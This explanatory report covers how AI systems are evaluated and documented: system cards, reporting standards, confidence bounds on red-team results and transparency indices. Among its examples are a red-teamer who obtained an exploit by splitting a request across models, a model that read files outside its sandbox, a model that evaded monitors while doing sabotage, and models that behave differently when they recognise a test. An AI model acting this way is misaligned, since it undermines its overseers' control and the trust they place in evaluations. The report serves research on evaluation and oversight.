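# Transparency and evaluation gaps in deployed AI systems, and the fragmentation of AI safety policy

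## How AI systems are tested before and after release

General-purpose AI systems are software that can write text, make images, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. The organisations that build them, called developers, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, companies and governments base release decisions partly on those tests, but the results do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. The report describes this as an evaluation gap.

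An evaluation is a planned test of what a model or system can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. Someone sets tasks, the system responds, and a person or program scores the responses. Testing is complicated because the system the public uses is rarely the same as the model that came out of training.

### From trained model to public product

Marlow is a hypothetical AI assistant that reads a user's email, browses the web and fills in forms. Its developer first collects and cleans an enormous amount of text and images. Before there is a model to test, staff can test this data by searching it for personal information, dangerous technical knowledge, and copies of the questions they plan to test the model with later.

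In the next stage, pre-training, tens of thousands of specialised chips or more adjust a neural network over weeks or months until it has picked up the patterns in the data. Staff can already test the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, such as several hundred chemistry questions with an answer key. The developer then refines the network with chosen examples and feedback on its answers, typically alternating between training and testing until the results meet its specification. It saves snapshots of the network along the way, and a test result may come from any of them. The "model" is the trained network without the product around it.

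To turn the model into Marlow, engineers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. They connect the email account and the browser, and add filters, usually called classifiers, to catch dangerous requests and answers. The deployed system is the model together with these instructions, tools and safeguards, and every later update. Bengio and colleagues use the example of ChatGPT, a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other components. Marlow is also an agent, a deployed system that takes actions with limited human involvement.

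The added parts can change test results considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, reports how the model responded to harmful requests in seven languages. With no system prompt, Anthropic counted 94.67% of the responses as harmless. With a near-final version of the production prompt for claude.ai, its consumer product, the figure was 99.53%. Failures therefore fell from about 5.3% to about 0.5%, with the production filters off in both tests. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 0% to 0.34%. Companies building products on the bare model need the results without a system prompt, while people using the app need the claude.ai results.

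Filters can make it unclear which model is being tested. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in material that an agent will read. In coding tasks, 9.26% of attempts succeeded. But Opus 4.8 had produced 95% of the valid responses, and no attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The test is a fair measure of the deployed system, but it provides very little evidence about Fable 5.1 alone. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when outsiders tested the earlier Claude Fable 5, some of their prompts were also refused or sent to Opus 4.8.

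Before launch, Marlow's developer can test the assembled product, hire outsiders to attack its filters and let a few customers try it. OpenAI, for instance, collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5. At launch, the developer decides who gets which version. Anthropic released one trained network as both Fable 5.1, which is for general use, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is for vetted users.

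Six weeks later the developer rewrites Marlow's instructions and connects a payment service. The model is the same, but nobody has tested the changed product, and the launch results come from the earlier version. The developer can rerun the old tests, write new ones for payments, or argue that the change is too small to matter. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows a real case of a product arriving after the model. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and on 29 September added an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

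### What the tests measure

Capability tests measure what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A low score can therefore come from a refusal or a poor prompt rather than a lack of capability, so testers work to bring out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Refusals lowered scores in Anthropic's biology tests, so for several of them the company used an earlier snapshot without the training that makes the model decline harmful requests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice exam with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. An exam score does not by itself show that a model can give practical help with a weapon, and Anthropic weighed it alongside several other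 kinds of evidence.

Safeguard tests measure whether protections hold when someone tries to get round them. The usual method is red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. It never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and having a second, weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic thinks the safeguard still held, because it expects less capable models to achieve comparable results unaided. That expectation may well be right, but the test did not establish it.

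Propensity tests measure how a system tends to behave, as opposed to what it is able to do. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks taken from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and counted flags for serious misaligned behaviour, roughly meaning conduct that departs from what the developer and users intend. GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises questionnaires that ask a model what it would do in an imagined situation, and real tasks are an improvement on these. They do less to address another of the paper's criticisms, that a single behaviour score depends heavily on the mix of situations in the test. Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. OpenAI lists this awareness among the limits on its alignment results.

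Uplift studies measure how much access to AI changes what a person can do. *Uplift* is the common term, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers report three scores: the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Without the human-alone score, it is hard to tell the model's contribution from the person's.

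An exercise that Anthropic ran with Frontier Design Group comes close to this design. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists. The pathologists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best microbiologist team beat one pathologist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model largely closes the expertise gap in this scenario. However, there were only five teams and all of them used the model, so the exercise compared two kinds of expert using AI. The evidence on working without AI is the participants' own opinion, with seven of nine saying they could not have completed the task without it.

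Monitoring after release shows how a system behaves with real users. OpenAI runs an automated monitor for misaligned behaviour on all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use in its public products. For Marlow, a monitor might catch payments to the wrong account, which no test before release would have revealed. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Monitors can also miss problems. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

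### Where the results appear

The model card, the oldest of the usual documents, originated in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018), which proposed that developers publish each model's intended uses, its performance and how that performance was evaluated. In practice, the evaluation sections are often missing or incomplete, according to a survey cited in *MetaGAI* (2026).

Large developers now mostly publish system cards, in which they report their evaluations of a newly released model or system. These can run to more than 200 pages, as the one for Fable 5.1 does. They also change after publication. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which the model had done best on one benchmark from "max effort" to "high effort". OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's health results 19 days after launch because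 it had misconfigured the original tests. Anyone quoting a figure from a system card should probably note the date.

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given threshold. It contains few or no results. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, which then required safeguards even for internal use.

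Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which weigh the capabilities of all its models at a given date against the protections in place. It does not write a separate report for each model. The August 2026 report covered the company's models and actions up to 15 July, so the September system card had to explain how Fable 5.1 changed the assessment. In Marlow's documents, the framework gives the threshold, the system card gives the score and the risk report gives the overall judgement.

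### Who tests, and who checks

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its systems or review its evidence, such as Trajectory Labs and METR, a nonprofit that studies how far models can work on their own. Some governments have also set up institutes that test models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Regulators instead enforce legal duties, including the disclosure of information about risk under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

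Because so many people are involved, four questions about Marlow are easy to confuse: whether the system was tested, whether the test was recorded, whether the record was published, and whether anyone outside has checked it.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether an AI system was tested before release. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, argued that, to the best of its writers' knowledge, Pro had been released without any safety evaluations. The title presents this as fact, but outsiders could see only that there was no published record, not whether OpenAI had run tests. OpenAI did explain its approach for the later GPT-5.5. It generally treats that model's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is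 the same model with more computing power working in parallel, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter.

A test can also leave no usable record. If a Marlow engineer tries a hundred awkward requests and saves none of the answers, the developer has tested its product but cannot show anyone the results.

Some test findings are recorded but kept private. While testing Fable 5.1, an outside partner caught the model reading files outside its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic published an account of the incident. Before publishing it, the company had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. The comparison showed that staff had grouped the incident with two other observations, which the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval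 to describe them and that it considered both less concerning than the published incident. Without the details, the public cannot judge whether the two observations were less concerning. This is a small example of a reporting gap, the absence from the public record of something a reader needs to interpret or repeat an evaluation.

Published benchmark scores can rarely be checked against a score from another party. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. That party was not always the developer, so the figure does not measure self-reporting. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

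Checks also vary in depth. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable its reporting was. It did not set out to test the models. METR did test Mythos 5.1, and according to Anthropic, METR's findings were consistent with the company's own view that the risk from automated AI research remained low.

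## What a report must contain for an evaluation to be checked

Suppose Marlow's system card lists a score of 62% on a test of laboratory virology and gives no other details. The developer has published a result, but an outsider would need about ten other facts to check it, or even to tell whether 62% is reassuring.

### The items a reader needs

An evaluation score could come from an early snapshot of the model, the finished model without its filters, or the product on sale. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to name each version they tested, state whether it matches the released one, and list the safeguards that were active. Without this information, readers can't tell whether refusals lowered the score. They also can't assume that safeguards always lower scores, because in two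 tests that McCaslin and colleagues cite, an OpenAI model scored higher with its mitigations than without them.

A reader also needs some idea of the questions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that without a sample question, readers could not tell whether the test required planning or only recalling facts. A developer can black out the dangerous parts of a sample question and still show how hard the question is. A developer that used only part of a longer test should explain how it chose the questions, since picking the hardest ones would lower the score.

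Even the answer format can change the finding. OpenAI gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question had one correct option, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must select every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, but someone reading OpenAI's report would have missed o3's improvement over o1.

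Prompts, settings and tools affect a model's score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* groups the settings, tools and computing budget as the "operational context". One common setting is temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words. Another is the maximum length of its output. If the limit is too low, the model may be cut off before it reaches an answer and marked wrong on a question it could have answered. Tools change what the test measures. If Marlow can search the web, the 62% partly reflects its skill at looking things up.

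Developers also differ in how hard they try to get a good score. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that averages 47.3% in its standard set-up and 52.6% with extra scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools. It reaches 63.7% when it also gets more time and credit for the best of five answers. The example shows why a low score can't rule out a dangerous capability unless the report describes how hard the developer tried to elicit it. The model's best single run of the standard test scores 68.8%, so it also matters whether a report gives the average or the maximum. For dangerous knowledge the maximum may matter more, because one good answer could be enough to do harm.

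Unless the test is multiple choice, readers need to know how the answers were graded. If people graded them, readers need to know the graders' qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If another language model graded them, readers need to know which model it was and what instructions it had, because researchers have found that models give higher marks to models from their own family. A marking scheme can also be too strict, for instance by rejecting a correct answer given in different units. Any of these could change Marlow's 62% score even if Marlow itself stayed the same.

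Chance also affects scores. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. Its success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89% (the 95% confidence interval), so a second model that answers 87 correctly might be no better. Publishing the results for each question would help, because comparing two models' answers to the same 100 questions can detect smaller differences than comparing their separate confidence intervals.

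A report must also give readers something to compare a score with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, and showed a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, which make the risk much easier to judge. The model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. But the comparison was flawed on the virology test, because the experts had taken a harder version with several correct options and Gemini had taken the easier one. A report should therefore document a human baseline as fully as the model's score.

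Finally, the report must state the risk threshold and the decision. If Marlow's developer had decided in advance that a score below 60% would rule out expert-level skill, it has to investigate a score of 62% further, but the same score looks reassuring if the developer chose a threshold of 65% after seeing the result. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state when they set the threshold, what they concluded, how this affected their actions, and how long staff had to consider the results before launch. They also ask what evidence would have changed the developers' minds. This matters because the test played no part in the release decision if no result could have changed it.

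### Reproducible, comparable, completely documented and valid

Even if a report contains all of these items, its results may not be comparable with those in another report. A result is reproducible if an outsider has enough detail to run the same test again, but two results are comparable only if the tests were similar enough for a difference between the scores to reflect the systems. Reuel and colleagues found three organisations reporting a score for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. For another model, QwQ-32B, scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro ranged from 11.96% to 76.40%. Even if each organisation had published every setting, making all of these results reproducible, a reader still couldn't determine which of two models was better by comparing one organisation's score for the first with another's for the second.

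Scores can also be comparable but impossible for outsiders to reproduce. This would happen if a government institute gave two models the same secret test under identical conditions.

A result is completely documented if its record covers everything the reporting scheme requires, so completeness depends on the scheme. By Reuel and colleagues' count, the record for the MMLU-Pro benchmark fills 26 of 28 fields, but 98% of the published scores on it lack a setting that an outsider would need to reproduce them.

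Validity, or construct validity, is whether a test measures what its designers say it measures. OpenAI's two scores of 59% were comparable because o3 and o1 took the same test, but the test may have been too easy to measure the difference between them. Marlow's developer could publish every question, prompt and answer from a multiple-choice quiz on payment fraud, so that anyone could rerun it and compare Marlow with its rivals. But choosing the right answer in a quiz is different from spotting a fake invoice in a crowded inbox, so the score might be a poor guide to how Marlow handles real payments. A month-long trial on customers' real email could be a much better guide, but no outsider could reproduce it because the emails are private.

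### Three reporting schemes

STREAM, which dates from August 2025, is the most detailed of the three schemes for reporting a single test. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to
- how the designers built and marked the test
- elicitation
- the model's results
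- the human or other baseline
- the developer's interpretation

A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and one point for meeting the fuller version. The information must appear in the model report itself, so a report that leaves out human scores on a benchmark gets no credit for them, even if the paper that introduced the benchmark includes them. A developer can withhold hazardous details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body and that body vouches for them in the report.

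Version 1 covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and its makers do not consider it sufficient for red-teaming or uplift studies. It also measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly reporting a bad test or a dangerous model, although readers would then have the information to see the problem.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, and all three authors then settled any differences. The companies had a chance to object. Reed and colleagues still thought some subjective judgement was unavoidable. None of the reports included a sample benchmark question, full details of elicitation, or a statement of which concrete results would have overturned the developer's conclusions. The reports came out before STREAM, so the findings show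 what developers left out by default, not how they responded to the standard.

Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues released in June 2026, addresses a different problem. Thousands of scores are scattered across leaderboards, papers and company blogs, often under inconsistent names. The team's software gathers these public records, matches up the names and shows readers which details are missing, so developers do not have to fill in another form. It replaces a bare claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" with a path of five levels:

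| Level | What it identifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that 0.994 is the share of correct answers on one part of one benchmark, in one organisation's collection, but some ambiguity remains. Elsewhere, Reuel and colleagues give Artificial Analysis's MATH-500 score for GPT-5 as 98.9%, perhaps because they average an organisation's scores across its different set-ups before comparing them with other organisations' scores.

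The software then runs four checks, including ones for reproducibility, completeness and provenance. The reproducibility check looks for the temperature and the maximum output length and, for agents, the testing software, the plan and the limits on the test. This is a bare minimum, since it does not cover the hardware or the random seed, which would let someone repeat the same random choices. The completeness check calculates how much of a 28-field record the published information fills. The provenance check shows whether the developer or somebody else reported the score.

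For comparability, it flags any gap between reported scores of more than 5% of the scale. That threshold isn't adjusted for chance. On a 30-question test, a difference of two answers triggers the flag. On a test with thousands of questions, a four-point gap would probably be real but would go unflagged. Reuel and colleagues assign no grades, partly because they worry that developers could present a fairly complete record as evidence of a rigorous test.

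The Canadian AI Safety Institute published its guidance on 8 July 2026, in a series by members of an international network of government evaluators. It is a short set of principles with no scoring system, and the institute describes it as consistent with NIST AI 800-2, a US guidance document. It applies to anyone who tests AI systems, including developers, contractors, governments and academics. At a minimum, the institute wants evaluators to explain:

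- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to
- what they measured and how
- which system they tested and with which settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any conflicts of interest

A report must state the evaluation's purpose, because the purpose affects how far the result applies. A test in which an ordinary user asks a question once is a poor guide to what happens when an attacker rephrases it hundreds of times. The report must also disclose conflicts of interest. Readers of a favourable report on Marlow, for example, would want to know if Marlow's developer had paid for it.

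The institute also distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments may get more sensitive material, and the developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it. Unlike STREAM, the institute's minimum list omits the risk threshold and the decision that followed. An evaluator could therefore meet the minimum without telling readers whether the result affected the release.

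### What 300 clean attempts can show

Suppose that Marlow's developer reports 300 attempts to get a harmful answer, none of which succeeded. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be higher. If Marlow failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean attempts in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. By the usual 95% standard, that is just unlikely enough to rule out a rate of 1% or more. In general, the upper bound p after n clean attempts is the solution to

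(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is roughly 3/n for large n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Other fields already report such bounds. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1995 recommendation that doctors report them for complications that have not yet occurred.

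A failure rate of 1% can produce many failures when a system is used often. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. Even 300 attempts without a failure are consistent with as many as about 9,900 failures over a million uses.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million uses |
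|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that it takes very many trials to show that a failure rate is very small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight sets of test prompts. Seven were large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100 prompts, could not rule out 0.1%. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% would get through 300 attempts without a failure about 74% of the time.

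Attackers can also try more than once. If the system fails on 1% of tries, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. With a hundred tries, it is about 63%.

All of these figures are valid only if the attempts were independent and resembled the use the reader cares about, and the grader marked them correctly. Their meaning also depends on what the developer counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared results from several developers. In one result, OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 tries at each, and Google counted challenges, with 5 to 30 tries at each.

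Marlow's 300 attempts could be ten prompts with 30 tries each. If Marlow always responds the same way to a given prompt, the developer has only ten observations, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 26%. If the developer instead ran 300 tasks with 30 independent tries at each, it made 9,000 attempts, and the bound for a single attempt falls to about 0.03%.

A report that gives only "0%" is even harder to interpret, because one failure in 300 also rounds to 0% but would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.6%. If there were no recorded failures but the grader misses half of the harmful answers, the bound roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. The result also depends on the definition of failure. *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compares a strict definition, which counts only harmful answers, with a broader one that adds failures to refuse and a third that also adds gibberish.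 Three hundred attempts with no failures under the strict definition might include several under a broader one.

A reader would also want to know where the prompts came from. If engineers had already used the same 300 prompts to improve Marlow's filters, a clean result would reveal little about how the filters handle new prompts. Prompts from ordinary users would reveal little about what skilled attackers could do. Even if the test prompts closely resemble real ones, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that real use often involves many times more queries than testing does, so rare failures may appear only after release.

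Readers can work out how likely repeated attempts are to produce a harmful answer only if the developer publishes results for each prompt, because the average failure rate doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. An average of 1% could mean that every prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, in which case trying one prompt ten times produces at least one harmful answer 9.6% of the time. It could also mean that one prompt in a hundred always produces a harmful answer and the rest never do. Trying a randomly chosen prompt ten times then works only 1% of the time, but anyone who finds a prompt that works can reuse and share it.

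Because Marlow is an agent, the developer also has to state whether it counted single actions or whole tasks. If each action had an independent 1% chance of a serious error, about 40% of 50-action tasks would contain at least one.

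## What developers publish about their models and products

Nearly all large developers publish capability scores for their models. Far fewer publish what outsiders would need to repeat the tests, and very few publish safety tests of the agents built on those models. Several research groups have tried to measure these gaps, but their results can conflict. For example, xAI ties for last in one ranking and places near the top of another.

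### Scores that outsiders cannot check

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people adapt for many products.) Each company scores 0 or 1 on each of 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including how the company tested it, and 36 cover what happens after release. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

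The final average was about 41. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, and all three sell mainly to businesses. The developers of the best-known models came in the middle, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. Midjourney and xAI each scored 14.

Ten of the indicators show most clearly what companies publish about their tests:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
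|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, run before release and published with it | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the capability tests | 0 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, run before release and published with it | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| The outside parties it hired to test for risks | 5 |
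| The safeguards it trained into the model | 8 |
| Tests of how well those safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

None of the 12 companies that published capability results earned the point for overlap, which required them to measure how much of the benchmarks appeared in their training data and publish what they found. If a benchmark's questions are in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and a high score could reflect memory more than skill. Some companies may have measured the overlap privately or removed the copies they found. Outsiders usually can't check because they don't have the data, so readers can't tell how much memorisation contributed to any of the 12 companies' scores.

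A company can miss a point even if it published relevant results. Google is not among the four companies credited with risk results, yet its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included the chemical and biological scores discussed earlier. A company can also earn the point with poor results, or with results for a model other than the one assessed. IBM reported scores between 0.81 and 0.87 on seven kinds of harmful content, where higher is better, but lower scores would also have met the indicator's definition. The scores that Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, although the Index assessed IBM on Granite 3.3.

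Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, is also different from explaining how the model was made and tested. The five companies with open weights scored higher on average than the other eight. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released weights and still scored below 35.

### Did transparency fall in 2025?

The average fell 17 points from 58 in the 2024 Index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, also describes transparency as declining in 2025. Some companies did become more secretive, but most of the 17-point fall probably comes from changes to the Index itself.

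The biggest change between editions was in which companies were scored. Five of the 14 companies scored in 2024 left, and those five had averaged above 60. The four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged below 22. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only five or six points.

The team also changed how it collected information. In 2024 every company wrote its own report, disclosing previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the team contacted 23 companies and seven agreed to write a report. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, the share agreeing fell from 74% to 30%. For six others, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Those six scored 25 on average, compared with 54 for the seven that wrote their own reports.

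Part of that difference may exist because companies that decline to write a report are more secretive anyway. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as a change log. Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of the six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. So companies without reports seem to disclose less, but the gap is smaller than in the total scores.

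Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the seven companies that did so in both years, the average score fell by less than two points, but some scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five lost points, including Meta, which lost 29, and OpenAI, which lost 14.

Even these comparisons are imperfect, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the team rewrote, split or merged others to make the remaining 36. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Others became easier to meet. Companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and can earn some points by explaining that a supplier holds the information.

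The best evidence of a decline is therefore the specific facts that companies have stopped disclosing. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company did so in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. These examples show that some companies became less open, but not that the industry as a whole became 17 points less transparent.

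### What the public record of scores leaves out

The Index covers 13 companies' flagship models as they stood in spring 2025. Evaluation Cards, the collection of about 102,000 public results, covers far more models but records much less about each one. Reuel and colleagues sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, such as one model's accuracy on MATH-500. In 96.5% of them, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits on the test were missing every time.

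Developers' own results had the least detail. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the collection includes both a result from the developer and one from someone else. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the others included 16.6% of them on average.

A blank entry can mean that nobody published the setting or that the software didn't find it. The team gathered results by converting the output of common testing programs, copying leaderboards and accepting contributions from volunteers. A leaderboard might describe its settings on a separate methods page, and a developer might put them in an appendix. For example, a table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, but refers readers to the system card for the method. Software that copied only the table would miss most of the settings,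 even if the system card listed them all.

The audit also found that the typical benchmark had only three of the 28 fields in its record filled in (10.7%), but the same problem affects this result. Much of the record comes from standardised descriptions that a separate program generates from papers and online repositories, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The typical benchmark therefore scored badly partly because the program hadn't described it yet, even if its designers had documented it well.

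The collection also over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models, and it can't include results that developers keep private. These limits may explain why the developer was the only source for 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks but only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Outsiders may run most of the public safety benchmarks, but developers also report many safety tests of their own design in system cards, and a collection built largely from leaderboards would miss many of these.

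The finding that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had only one reporting party has a similar weakness, since a second result might exist outside the sources the software searched. The 51.9% rate of disagreement mentioned earlier represents 94 of only 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model. Of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporting party, only 7.2% showed a gap above the 5% threshold, presumably because many of the parties had used different metrics that couldn't be compared. The audit is therefore good evidence that scores often conflict where they can be compared, but it can't show how often they would conflict for the pairs with only one reporting party.

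### System cards in 2026

By late 2026 the largest developers were publishing much more than a table of scores. In September, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, containing about 476,000 words, in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. Its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's archive entry, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

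A long card can still leave out basic facts. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of those two models are undisclosed. This fits Anthropic's results in the Index, where it earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what went into its model but did much better on disclosing its tests and policies.

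The cards also differ in what they cover. Campsie and colleagues found that some concentrate on capability benchmarks and others on safety, behaviour or the decision to release. The number of numerical tests reported ranges from a handful to dozens. Even when two developers use the same benchmark, their test settings may differ.

Developers often compare a new model with their own older ones, which avoids some of these problems but shows only whether the new model improves on its predecessors. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on LessWrong, reviews OpenAI's results for its September model. In those results, Astra resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) better than its predecessors and behaved more safely in higher-risk situations than GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer choosing between Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 would need both companies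 to run the same attacks.

Risk levels are also hard to compare across developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This description is clear and useful, but OpenAI defined the level itself, so readers can't tell from the label whether Astra is more dangerous than a model that another company assessed under different rules.

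A single card sometimes reports results from two versions of a test. On 22 September, 19 days after launch, OpenAI (2026) noted in the Astra card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Publishing both sets of results is better than quietly replacing the old ones, but anyone comparing Astra with a later model will still have to check which version of the test was used for each.

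### Why a tested model can be part of an untested agent

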